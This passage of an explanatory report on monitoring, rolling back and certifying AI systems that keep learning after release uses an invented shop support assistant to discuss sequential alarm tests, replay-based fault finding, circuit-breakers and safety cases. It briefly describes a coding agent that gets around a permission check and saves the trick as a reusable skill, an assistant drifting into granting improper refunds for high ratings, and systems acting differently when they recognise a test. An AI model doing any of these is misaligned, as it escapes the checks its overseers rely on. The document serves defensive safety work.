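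Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiment with this proposal, and nobody appears to have built the complete sandbox yet. The repeated tests by Shao and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues resemble the fourth step, but neither team trained a monitor to forecast the results. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one precedent for forecasting, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a conversation.

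*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends varying the test sequences in how often users repeat themselves, the order in which they reveal things, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. It cautions that tests with simulated users can't establish whether real people would become distressed or dependent. A system that chooses its own inputs may also behave differently if it recognises the sandbox as a test.

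*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a system gains from experience, separately from what its model could already do. In its tests, agents often overfitted to what they had just seen, and simply keeping past experience in the prompt worked better than dedicated memory systems. The benchmark does not measure safety, so testers would have to add their own measures of it.

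For the support assistant, a monitor might take a customer's notes, the current adapter versions and the next 20 messages, then forecast the chance that improper refunds will exceed 3% at the next checkpoint. If the monitor is well calibrated, the rate will exceed 3% in about a fifth of the cases where it forecast a 20% chance. The shop should check this on whole trajectories held out of the monitor's training, because neighbouring checkpoints in one trajectory are so similar that a monitor could do well on them without learning anything general. The monitor should also be more accurate than a forecast that nothing will change.

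### Letting two parts learn apart and together

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the sandbox for whole systems. Testers could apply it to modules by changing which parts may learn, though nobody has yet tried the design below. Suppose the shop wants to know what happens when the tool-use adapter and the router both learn. Every run starts from the same saved system and uses the same customer messages. Each part that learns goes through the messages once, and all other parts stay fixed. The figures are invented and show the average share of test conversations that end in an improper refund.

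| What learns | Improper refunds |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 1.0% |
| Adapter alone | 2.0% |
| Router alone | 1.5% |
| Both at the same time | 5.5% |
| Adapter first, then router | 3.5% |
| Router first, then adapter | 5.0% |
| Each alone, then combined | 3.0% |

The bottom row needs no extra learning, because testers combine the finished adapter from one run with the finished router from another in the same system.

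The interaction formula from the four-cell test gives the joint effect of learning at the same time:

5.5 − 2.0 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 3.0 percentage points

For the versions that learned apart, it gives

3.0 − 2.0 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 0.5 percentage points

A version test of separately trained parts would therefore have measured half a point of interaction. The other 2.5 points appear only when each part learns while the other is changing. The order effect is the difference between the two sequences, 5.0 − 3.5 = 1.5 points, possibly because the adapter trains only on the conversations the router sends it, so training the router first changes the adapter's training data.

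Every run must use the same messages, but the assistant should answer them afresh each time and learn from what happens. If both parts instead trained on fixed records and neither update depended on the other part, the two sequences would produce the same adapter and router, and the test could never detect an order effect.

Order can also matter when both parts are learning regions that train on the same data. Suppose regions a and b reduce the same error, each taking one step with learning rate η. Let g_a and g_b be the slopes of the error at the starting weights, and let H_ba be the second derivatives that link the two regions. Then

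b, if b moves first = b − η g_b

b, if a moves first ≈ b − η g_b + η² H_ba g_a

The extra term exists because a's step changes the slope that b then follows. It is small for a single pair of steps, since η is small and the term contains η², but a system may take many thousands of steps. The term is zero when H_ba is zero.

Random variation between runs can look like an interaction or an order effect, so the shop has to repeat each condition with different random seeds. Suppose the results of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With three runs per condition, the 95% interval for the order effect runs from about −1.9 to 4.9 points, which is too wide to be useful. With ten runs it narrows to about 0.1 to 2.9, and the interval for the interaction is about 1.2 to 4.8. Asking more test questions after a single run can't replace repeated runs, because the answers describe only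 the version that run produced.

Gong and colleagues recommend the same kind of matched comparison for a single part, with one run in which the part can learn and another in which it can't.

### The cost, and the failures that 50 runs miss

Five conditions involve learning, so ten runs of each make 50 trajectories. With ten checkpoints per trajectory and 1,000 test items per checkpoint, the shop needs 50 × 10 × 1,000 = 500,000 responses. At three cents each, the price in Bhardwaj's experiments, they would cost $15,000. At $5 each, the price of a complex run on a frontier model, they would cost $2.5 million. Neither figure includes the cost of the conversations that the system learns from.

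The shop could use 100 items at the first nine checkpoints and 1,000 at the last, which cuts the total to 95,000. With 100 items, it would detect a jump from 1% to 20% but could easily miss a rise from 1% to 3%.

The number of trajectories is harder to reduce. If a bad outcome occurs on 1% of trajectories, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of histories lead to the bad outcome, 50 runs have about a 39% chance of showing it at least once. For a 95% chance, the shop needs about 299 runs, or nearly 3 million responses under the full plan. The 39% also assumes that all 50 runs resemble ordinary use. In the design above, only ten runs let both parts learn at the same time, and the chance of seeing the outcome in those ten is just under 10%. The shop has 10,000 returning customers with separate memories, so at the same 1% rate, about 100 of them would have a badly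 behaved assistant.

Rare outcomes are also a problem for the predictive monitor, which can't learn the warning signs of a failure that never occurs in its training data. Testers can look for such failures deliberately, for example by having simulated customers reward every improper refund. This may produce the examples the monitor needs, but it doesn't show how often ordinary customers would cause the same failure.

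### Two obstacles to forecasting

Pacchiardi and colleagues name two properties of learning systems that could defeat the sandbox. One is sensitivity to small differences. A monitor relies on similar systems with similar experiences ending up alike. In a chaotic system they move apart exponentially:

gap after time t ≈ starting gap × e^(λt)

The number λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and when it is positive, small gaps grow. If the gap doubles every week, measuring the starting state ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only about three weeks. Weather forecasters face this limit even though they understand the physics well.

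Pacchiardi and colleagues consider chaos plausible in AI systems that learn, because the processes that combine text, manage memories and update weights are all complex and nonlinear, but they have not measured it. The shop could test for it by copying the assistant, changing one word in one copy's notes on a customer, and giving both copies the same messages and random seeds. If the copies diverged exponentially, that would be evidence of chaos. If they stayed close, that would be weaker evidence against it, since the system may still be chaotic in situations the testers didn't try.

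The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, called attractors. A run that starts near one attractor settles into it, so testers learn nothing about the others. Shao and colleagues' service agent suggests how a bad attractor might form. The agent grants a refund, gets a high rating and remembers it, so it grants more refunds, which bring more high ratings. Every sandbox run could end well even if some rare sequence of messages would lead to a pattern like this. An attacker can search for such a sequence, and the resulting behaviour may continue long after the attack stops.

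Gong and colleagues describe an experiment in which testers introduce a harmful influence, let the system learn from it, then remove the influence while keeping everything the system learned. The shop could reward improper refunds for 20 sessions and then return to honest ratings. If improper refunds remain common, the assistant has retained the change. But if the harmful ratings continue in some other form, testers can't tell whether the assistant has retained the habit or is still learning it.

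Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that the severity of both obstacles is an empirical question. They want evaluators to start with today's chatbots and memory systems, and developers to choose learning methods that are easier to forecast. One candidate is a contractive update rule, which brings any two states z₁ and z₂ closer together when they receive the same experience:

distance between new states ≤ k × distance between old states, with k below 1

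If k is 0.9, ten updates shrink a gap to at most 35% of its original size. Such a rule would help with both obstacles, because small differences fade and different starting points converge. But the effects of old experience fade in the same way, which is a serious drawback in a memory that is supposed to last.

Developers could also change what the system is rewarded for. Rewarding curiosity leads it into states that testers would otherwise miss, but makes it more sensitive to small differences. Rewarding it for avoiding surprise makes it steadier, but may leave it stuck in a bad pattern. Developers could control the system more directly by capping its accumulated experience at the amount over which forecasts remain reliable. They can also pause or reverse learning when forecasts begin to fail, as the section on monitoring describes.

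Pacchiardi and colleagues have not tested these designs on a general-purpose system, and they accept that there may be no general-purpose design that avoids both obstacles. Limiting how much experience the assistant accumulates seems the most practical option for the shop, because it works even if nobody understands why forecasts fail after a certain point. However, the assistant then forgets, or stops learning, sooner than customers might like.

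### Simulating months of memory

A sandbox also needs realistic histories. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* presents the researcher Alex Mallen's objection that testers may be able to write a synthetic memory as large as a real one, but that it is much harder to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form over months of use.

The dishwasher refund involved such a chain, which ran from one damaged delivery to the router's choice of settings months later. A tester who filled the memory with 50 plausible but unrelated notes would probably never create it. Longer chains would be even harder to invent, because each answer affects what the customer says next and what the assistant writes down.

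One alternative is to test copies of the system at regular intervals during real use. These copies have real histories, but testing them takes many resources, and by then customers have already been using the system. Companies may instead test without realistic memories and hope that the results carry over. The essay expresses cautious optimism that this will be good enough if what the system learns is readable text and can't take it far from the tested version.

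That argument works fairly well for the support assistant's user memory. Each customer has at most 50 short notes, so testers can read real ones with permission, write difficult combinations and check how the assistant responds. They don't have to simulate every conversation that might have produced those notes. The argument works less well for the product-knowledge adapter. Even with a limit on how much its weights can change, testers can't write by hand the weights that a year of real questions would produce.

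## Monitoring after release and undoing an update

An update that passed every test can still harm a shop's customers once it is live. The shop then has to notice the harm, find the part responsible and undo the change, which it can do only if it was already keeping the right records.

### What to record

Every reply and tool call should be logged with the exact version of the system that produced it, including the customer's notes and the router's settings. The shop lacked this record when it tried to reproduce the dishwasher refund. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) count versioned records, with personal details removed where necessary, among the core components of an agent. Removing those details can make a reply harder to reproduce, because the redacted prompt may produce a different one. The shop could keep complete records under restricted access for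 90 days and redacted ones for longer.

Version labels help once somebody has noticed a failure. To notice one, the shop needs other records.

| Record | How the shop collects it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts | Sends the same prompts every night, with learning off | Changed behaviour on known cases |
| Checked outputs | Staff judge a random sample of real replies and refunds | Harm to customers |
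| Module changes | Measures the size and direction of each update | A part that is moving away from its tested version |
| Router traffic | Averages each adapter's strength for each type of request | An adapter that has dropped out of use |
| Disagreement | Runs the reference version on some live messages without sending its replies | Changed behaviour that no fixed prompt covers |

The fixed prompts must stay out of every memory and training set, or the assistant may learn to pass them.

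The direction of an adapter's updates shows whether they accumulate. After a year of equal-sized weekly updates, the adapter is 52 steps from its starting point if they all point the same way, but typically only about seven (√52) if their directions are random. A steady direction suggests that something in the training data keeps moving the adapter that way, and staff should find out what it is. For user memory, the shop can count the notes that each session adds, deletes and rewrites.

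*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that measures disagreement between a model's behaviour before and after a change, with a setting for how much difference to tolerate. The test detected changes in toxicity and translation performance using hundreds of prompts. On live messages, some disagreement between the two versions is welcome, because the reference version has no information about products launched since its release.

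The shop should also record each draft before staff correct it. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses a hospital algorithm, TREWS, that reduced deaths by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. When treatment succeeds, a correct warning can look like a false one. Similarly, if staff stop improper refunds before payment, counting only paid refunds will make a bad adapter look safe.

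### Drift and harm

Input drift is a change in the messages customers send, module drift is a change in a part's contents, and harm is a rise in bad outcomes. Each can occur without the others. After a product recall, the assistant might get ten times as many questions about one dishwasher and answer them all correctly. The product-knowledge adapter changes whenever it learns a new catalogue, as the shop intends. A slight change in an adapter can lead the assistant to approve bad refunds, even when customers ask the same questions as before.

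Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should go off only when a change in the data harms the model's performance. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, then tested it on images with motion blur, added zigzag lines or off-centre digits. Only moving the digits off-centre consistently and seriously reduced accuracy, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. In a second experiment, with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently harmed performance. An alarm for unusual inputs could have gone off for every change in both experiments.

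Drift is still a useful signal to look more closely. If router traffic changes sharply, staff can check more outputs that week. After an alarm for harm, they can use the record of which modules changed to decide where to start.

### Checking every day without extra false alarms

An ordinary statistical test controls the chance of a false alarm for one check at a sample size chosen in advance. If the shop repeats the test every morning, each repeat adds another chance of one. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard confidence bound set to a 10% error rate. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked once, but quickly exceeded it when they checked after every new observation. Dividing the 10% among all the checks restores the guarantee, but makes the test slower to detect real changes.

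Their alternative is a sequential test, which stays valid however often someone looks at it. Let U be an upper bound on the error rate before release, and Lₜ a lower bound on the average error rate over the t outputs checked since. The alarm sounds when

Lₜ > U + tolerance

The tolerance is the rise the shop will accept. The lower bound holds at every t simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level δ chosen in advance, even if monitoring never ends. The method requires independent outputs and an error measure with a fixed range. Labels can arrive late, as when the shop learns weeks afterwards that a refund was improper. The open-source library MAPIE includes an implementation.

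*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer approach called testing by betting. In a simple version, a gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that 1% of outputs are unsafe, suspecting that the true rate is 2%. Each unsafe output doubles the gambler's money, because it is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%. Each safe output multiplies the money by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches £1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. The shop can therefore check the total after every output and sound the alarm at £1,000, without raising the risk of a false alarm above that level.

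This simple version also works when outputs affect one another, as they do when the assistant learns from its own conversations. The guarantee holds as long as the chance of an unsafe output, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 1%.

### How long detection takes

If the unsafe rate really has risen to 2%, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows on average by a fixed amount per output. The number of checked outputs before the alarm is therefore about

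ln(1/0.001) / [0.02 ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99)] = 6.91 / 0.00391 ≈ 1,765

The figures below come from the same calculation for other rises, with the bets tuned to each rise. The last column is for one trade customer with a personal memory and 20 checked outputs a day.

| Unsafe rate rises from 1% to | Checked outputs needed | At 500 a day | At 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | About 6,300 | 13 days | 316 days |
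| 2% | About 1,765 | 3.5 days | 88 days |
| 3% | About 525 | 1 day | 26 days |
| 10% | About 50 | A few hours | 2.5 days |

Small rises take far longer to detect than large ones. At 50,000 conversations a month, a rise in unsafe responses from 1% to 2% would mean about 59 extra unsafe responses in the 3.5 days before the alarm.

These figures are averages, and they are optimistic because they assume that the shop knows the old rate exactly, that staff recognise every unsafe output and that the test starts at the moment the rate rises. The last assumption matters a great deal because the gambler slowly loses money while the assistant is safe. After 10,000 outputs at 1%, the gambler has almost nothing left to bet, and a rise to 2% would then take about 9,700 outputs to detect, or 19 days at 500 a day. Podkopaev and Ramdas's running average has a similar weakness. After 100 days at 1%, the average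 takes another 100 days at 2% to reach 1.5%.

A classical method called CUSUM solves this by topping the gambler back up to £1 whenever they have less. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to language-model agents. With top-ups, a late rise again takes roughly 1,765 outputs to detect, but the shop can no longer cap the chance of ever getting a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a weaker guarantee for restarted tests, an average of at least 1/δ outputs before a false alarm, which here is only 1,000 outputs, or two days. A rough calculation for these rates puts the real average in the hundreds of thousands of outputs, or about two years, so CUSUM is the better choice for the shop.

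Staff time usually limits how many outputs the shop can check. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many from a machine, such as a language model acting as a judge. In its simplest form, their estimate is

unsafe rate ≈ judge's rate on unchecked outputs + (staff's rate − judge's rate on outputs that staff checked)

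Suppose the judge flags 3% of 10,000 unchecked outputs. On another 500 outputs that staff also checked, the judge flags 3.5% and staff flag 2%. The judge's rate is 1.5 percentage points too high on the checked outputs, so the corrected estimate is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5%. The false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the judge is, because the staff labels correct its bias, but a bad judge saves little time. Other methods, such as the one in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), need no labels after release but depend on assumptions that are hard to check without labels.

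### What pooling hides

Most customers of an appliance shop write a few times a year, so a test of one customer's outputs would never finish. The shop can pool everyone's outputs and reach 500 checks a day. Pooling works well for the four shared parts, because a fault in one of them can affect all customers.

Pooled monitoring works badly for user memory. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 customers have memories that make half of their assistant's responses unsafe, while the rate for everyone else stays at 1%. If all customers write equally often, the pooled rate is only 1.49%, and the alarm takes about two weeks to go off. Even then, it doesn't show that the problem is confined to 100 people. Pooling can also hide a fault completely. If the rate doubles to 2% for half the customers and falls to zero for the rest, the average stays at 1%.

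Testing each customer separately creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms. At a level of 0.001, 10,000 separate tests could produce about ten. Keeping the overall level at 0.001 requires a level of one in ten million for each test, which lengthens the trade customer's 88 days to 206.

As a compromise, the shop can pool customers with similar memories, such as everyone with a note about returns or everyone whose notes make the router turn the product-knowledge adapter down. The shop can also copy one customer's memory, switch learning off and run 1,765 varied test prompts on the copy. At three cents a response, this costs about $53 and takes hours instead of months. Testing every customer's memory this way would cost about $530,000, so the shop should reserve it for a random sample and for memories that look unusual. The results may not hold for the customer's own questions, which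 may differ from the test prompts.

### Finding the part responsible

Guessing the cause of a failure from the logs is unreliable. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites earlier work in which attempts to explain failures afterwards identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. The shop can do better by restoring its parts separately to test which one caused the failure.

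1. Replay the failure on the logged system version, with tools that only pretend to pay refunds. Repeat it about 100 times, because the same version may fail only sometimes.
2. Restore one part at a time to its reference version, keep the rest as logged, and repeat.
3. If no single part explains the failure, restore the parts in pairs.

Suppose the assistant has again paid a refund outside the 30-day limit, and the shop gets these invented results.

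| Parts restored | Improper refunds in 100 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| User memory | 37 |
| Product-knowledge adapter | 35 |
| Tool-use adapter | 41 |
| Router | 39 |
| Refusal module | 38 |
| User memory and product-knowledge adapter | 1 |

Two parts are at fault, and either can cause the refund without the other. The customer's memory contains the note "late returns are fine", and the adapter has learned the same rule from staff answers. The refunds therefore stop only when the shop restores both. The differences between the first six rows are small enough to be chance, so a team that looked only at those rows might conclude that no part was at fault.

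Restoring one part can also stop a failure that needs two new parts together, so the shop should test every part even after it finds one whose restoration stops the failure. Testing each of the five parts alone, each of the ten pairs, and the original version takes 1,600 replays across 16 versions, which costs about $48 at three cents per replay.

When the shop restores the memory for a replay, it has to rebuild the prompt, because the saved prompt still contains the bad note. The replay shows where the fault is now, which may not be where it began. If the fault is in the memory, staff should use the log of writes to find the session in which the assistant wrote the note, then examine the system version that was running then.

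### Why rollback can fail

Reloading old weights restores only those weights, and the rest of the system may have changed in response to the bad version.

Restoring the old version of one part may not undo an update, because another part may have adapted to the new version. Suppose a shop's AI system gets a new tool-use adapter that issues too many refunds. When the router is next trained, it learns to keep that adapter almost off whenever a customer mentions money. If the shop then restores the old adapter, the router keeps that one almost off too, and customers with valid claims get no refund. The shop has to restore or retrain the router as well.

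The bad version's output may also have entered memories or training data. Gong and colleagues warn that removing an original source may not remove its downstream effects. They describe a coding agent that gets around a permission check and stores the trick as a reusable skill. Later workflows use the skill, and a model trained on those workflows may learn the trick too. Deleting the skill then would not change the trained model. They cite one possible repair, MemTX, which records where each memory came from and what depends on it.

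If the shop takes three weeks to find the fault, the bad version may have handled 35,000 conversations. Staff should use the version labels to set aside every note and training example from those conversations, then retrain any part that learned from them, starting from its last clean version. The cause may also remain. If customers gave high ratings to improper refunds, the restored adapter will learn from new ratings to grant them again unless the shop changes how it uses ratings.

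Finally, the old version may no longer fit the shop's current policies and software. The returns policy may have changed, or the payment company may have altered the tool that issues refunds. If the shop has replaced the base model, an old adapter may work badly with the new one. Staff could find such problems before an emergency by loading each rollback version in a test environment every month and running the fixed prompts.

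The evidence for these failures is mostly indirect, such as the earlier results on adapters moved to a changed base model. It does not show how often restoring one module of a learning system fails.

### One part or the whole system

Restoring one part to an earlier version keeps what the others have learned. It is the better choice when replays clearly trace the fault to that part, nothing else has trained on its output, and testers have already run the resulting combination. If any of these conditions fails, restoring the part would replace a known fault with a combination whose behavior is unknown.

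Restoring the whole system brings back a combination of parts that testers examined together. It is suitable when serious harm has an unknown cause or when faults have spread to several parts. But the shop loses everything the assistant has learned since, and changes in policies and outside tools can still affect the restored system. The shop can keep customers' notes in a separate file that staff can read but the assistant can't.

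The shop can delay the choice by first sending all refunds to staff, which limits the damage within minutes. It should also save a copy of the faulty version and its logs for the replays and for any incident report the law requires. It can then restore the whole system if the harm is serious, find the cause, and bring back the good updates one at a time. Before normal service resumes, the restored version should pass the fixed-prompt tests in the surroundings it will run in.

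### When learning should pause automatically

Some monitoring software responds to a problem by retraining the model. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on a European Union site, describes pipelines that do this and stresses that operators must be able to trace what changed and return to an earlier version. For a system whose parts already learn on their own, pausing learning is a safer response to an alarm than automatic retraining. Retraining is risky because it can use the outputs that caused the alarm as training data, and it changes the system before anyone has found the fault.

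Pacchiardi and colleagues propose circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a system becomes hard to predict or moves towards behaviour that testers have not studied. For the support assistant, learning should pause when:

- the test for unsafe outputs sounds an alarm
- the assistant fails any fixed prompt that the shop has marked as critical
- a part exceeds its maximum distance from the reference version, or router traffic leaves its tested range
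- forecasts from the sandbox monitor start to miss by more than their stated uncertainty
- version labels, logs or staff checks stop arriving.

The final condition matters because a broken monitor raises no alarms, which looks just like safety.

A pause is less disruptive than a rollback, so it can have a lower threshold. At a level of 0.05 instead of 0.001, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 765 checked outputs, or a day and a half. But with CUSUM's top-ups, that threshold would also cause a false pause about every two weeks. The shop could pause learning at the lower threshold and send refunds to staff at the higher one.

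Pausing learning prevents further changes but does not fix the existing fault. The pause should also cover every part that trains on the suspect part's output, or the fault will keep spreading. Under the support assistant's dependency table, a fault in almost any part means pausing all five. New customer notes can wait in a queue until a person outside the learning process allows learning to resume.

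### Monitors need their own versions

A monitor's threshold can become outdated when the system changes, as the refusal module's did when a new adapter worded its promises more cautiously. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in image classifiers that keep updating their weights on unlabelled images. The paper's monitor uses the model's uncertainty as a sign of error. One common updating method trains the model to be more certain, so its uncertainty falls over time whether or not its answers improve, and a fixed threshold stops working.

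They therefore adjust the threshold after every update. The updated model classifies the same 1,000 labelled images as before, and the monitor uses the threshold that best separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The definition of an error and the original model's error rate stay fixed. The monitor detected serious failures on several datasets, including one in which an excessive learning rate made a model put every image in the same category. With heavy image noise, it raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every updating method tested.

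This is the closest available evidence on monitoring a system that learns after release, but it has clear limits. Schirmer and colleagues allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, far above the shop's 0.1%. They caution that detection may still be too slow where late alarms are harmful. Uncertainty also didn't work as a warning sign for methods that update only the last layer, so they had to use a different measure. An image's correct label stays the same whatever the model does, but a new adapter writes new drafts, so the shop's staff would have to judge a fresh sample after each update.

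*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn or drift. The shop therefore has good reason to adjust the threshold on a risk score, but it should not adjust the rate of harm it accepts. If it reset its baseline to the latest month's figures, a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 2% would soon count as normal. Podkopaev and Ramdas found a related weakness in one family of drift tests, where evidence of a change can fade as the changed data become the new normal.

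Gong and colleagues want changes to an evaluator to be tracked as part of the system's configuration. The inventory should therefore list each monitor's version, and every alarm should be logged with it. Otherwise a fall in alarms could mean either a safer assistant or a less sensitive monitor. The shop can check which by running the old and new monitors on the same saved outputs. It needs the same check for a language model used as a judge, because a supplier may update the judge without notice. A sudden change in how far the judge's labels differ from the staff's would be an early sign of such an update.

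## The safety case and outside review

A shop that has tested its assistant, limited its updates and set up monitoring still has to show its board, insurer or regulator why these measures make the assistant safe enough. Engineers make that argument in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The support assistant's safety case is unusual because it has to cover versions of the system that don't exist yet when the reviewer reads it.

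### A claim tree for the support assistant

A claim tree starts with the claim the shop wants a reviewer to accept and splits it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The top claim could be that, until the next full review, fewer than 2% of the assistant's responses are unsafe, including improper refunds. Because an average can hide a few customers whose versions of the assistant have dangerous memories, the shop should add that fewer than 1% of customers have a version that gives unsafe responses more than 5% of the time. Four smaller claims support the top claim.

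| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part stays within its stated limits | Each part's distance from the reference version, and the share of fixed questions it answers differently | A part that causes harm while inside its limits, or a changeable part missing from the inventory | A new part, a new base model or a looser limit |
| Testers have covered the listed interactions | Four-cell tests, the 12-run plan with its rollback versions, and runs in which parts learn together | A harmful combination that nobody listed | A new dependency, or an incident that replays trace to two parts |
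| The update process enforces the limits | Logs of accepted and rejected updates, and trials in which the process stopped deliberately bad ones | One update that went live without passing its tests | Any change to the tests, the approvers or the logging |
| Monitoring detects breaches in time | Faults that testers planted in a copy of the live messages, with the time until each alarm | Harm that customers reported before any alarm sounded | A new monitor version, fewer staff checks or a late alarm |

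The shop should restrict the assistant at once when something defeats a claim, for example by sending refund requests to staff. If something only reopens the claim, the shop needs fresh evidence before relying on it again.

The four claims are not quite enough to support the top one. The argument also requires that a version close to a tested one behave like it, which for learned parts is mostly an assumption. The simulated service agent that became unsafe after one well-rated refund is evidence against it. The shop should add the assumption to the tree as a fifth claim, so that a reviewer can challenge it. If the reviewer doubts it, the safety case has to rely more on monitoring.

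The safety case needs to define "in time" as a number of extra unsafe responses before the alarm. With 500 checked outputs a day, if the unsafe rate rises from 1% to 3%, about 35 extra unsafe responses get through before the alarm. If it rises to 2%, 59 get through. Smaller rises let through more because they take longer to detect. A rise to 1.2% takes 73 days to trigger the alarm and lets through about 240. The shop can therefore promise an alarm within 100 extra unsafe responses only for rises to 2% or more.

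The claims can also fail together. If the logging software drops records, the shop loses evidence for the limits, the update process and the monitoring at once. Rushby's *Compositional Assurance* describes an aircraft incident in which backups failed in this way. Two engines shut down near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London, and the crew found that the aircraft was critically low on fuel. Two computers monitored the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to send its readings to the other systems. Both had faults, and the selection logic picked the one that could not send anything. Further backups stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed.

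### Certifying parts separately

The shop would save a lot of work if it could approve a new adapter without re-examining the whole assistant. Aviation engineers have wanted something similar for decades. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) explained that regulators certified aeroplanes as wholes and had no established basis for certifying software components separately. This discouraged companies from developing components that regulators could largely approve in advance for use in several aircraft. Rushby proposed using assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component has a contract stating what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return.

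Rushby's slides on *Modular Certification* give the example of an engine controller that supplies thrust data to a thrust reverser. Engineers certify each one using assumptions about the other, and want to conclude that the real pair is safe. For two components, the reasoning is:

if assumption A₁ holds, component 1 delivers guarantee G₁

if assumption A₂ holds, component 2 delivers guarantee G₂

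G₁ implies A₂, and G₂ implies A₁

therefore the pair delivers G₁ and G₂

Two components can each rely on the other's guarantees without circular reasoning if both start correctly and each guarantee at one moment depends only on assumptions about earlier moments.

Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) gives a numerical example of component contracts. Component A assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output below twice that input. Component B makes the same assumption and guarantees an output below the input plus 15. Component C adds the outputs of A and B. If A and B both receive a system input below 10, A's output is below 20 and B's is below 25, so the total is below 45. This meets the system's guarantee of an output below 50, and checking it doesn't require looking inside A or B.

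Even for conventional software, strict certifiers were slow to accept certifying a system from separate assessments of its components. In *Compositional Certification*, Rushby knew of no stringent regime that endorsed this approach. Because components interact, certifiers examined the whole system and the inside of every component. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, though it had some weak mechanisms for reusable software. Rushby adds that the contracts between components must also cover failures. Otherwise, one component's failure can break an assumption that the next component relies on, causing a chain of failures.

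Learned parts make the method weaker still, because their guarantees are usually averages. Suppose the shop's adapters are guaranteed to produce at most 2% unsafe drafts, and the refusal module is guaranteed to miss at most 10% of unsafe drafts. Multiplying the two gives a limit of 0.2% unsafe responses. But testers measured the 10% on drafts from the old adapters. A new adapter could stay within the 2% limit and still produce the kind of unsafe draft that the module misses. Up to 2% of responses would then be unsafe, ten times the calculated limit, even though each part had met its contract in testing.

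To repair the contract, the shop would have to add the assumption that new drafts resemble the test drafts in every way that matters to the module, and nobody knows how to write that down completely. The uncertainty in the measurements also adds up across contracts. If each of five contracts has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 25%.

A contract also covers only the connections someone has listed. Rushby's *Modular Certification Research Activities* includes partitioning, which stops faults from spreading between programs on a shared computer, and coupling through the plant (the physical equipment the software controls). Two controllers that exchange no data can still affect each other through the aircraft they both steer. Customers link the support assistant's parts in a similar way, because the assistant's answers affect what they ask next.

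Contracts are still useful for detecting when an assumption fails. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* turns them into checks that a monitor makes while the system runs, because current verification methods can't reach the certification levels that aerospace requires for highly complex autonomous systems. The shop could do the same by checking every day that at most 2% of drafts are unsafe and that the router's settings are within their tested range. If an assumption fails, the assistant can pass the affected cases to staff.

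### Keeping the case up to date

Safety engineers can also divide a safety case into modules, so that an expected change reopens only the part of the argument it affects. A dynamic safety case goes further and connects the argument to live data. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the idea in 2015 for systems whose operation keeps producing new safety evidence. In late 2024, Cârlan and colleagues adapted it to frontier AI. They link claims to measured indicators, so that software can flag a claim when new data put it in doubt. Their example concerns a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Their work provides a design and a worked template, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on a system that learns after release.

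For the support assistant, each claim in the tree would have a status that changes with events. If the payment company alters the tool that issues refunds, the software reopens the claim about how the tool-use adapter and the refusal module interact, because testers examined them with the old tool. Staff handle refunds while testers repeat the four-cell test. The evidence on product questions remains valid, so the assistant keeps answering them. Limiting the retest this way saves time only if the dependency table correctly lists what the refund tool affects.

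Software can update the numbers in a safety case, but it can't check whether the reasoning still holds. Every indicator could be green even though the assumption that similar versions behave alike is no longer true. The shop should therefore have people reread the whole argument every quarter.

### Approving each version or approving the process

An outside approver can examine every version before customers use it, or examine the update process and accept whatever passes through it.

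Approving each version of a system gives the approver a definite object to test and a clear point at which to refuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours this for frontier models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wants qualified third parties to test models before release, as the FAA does with aircraft, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw them.

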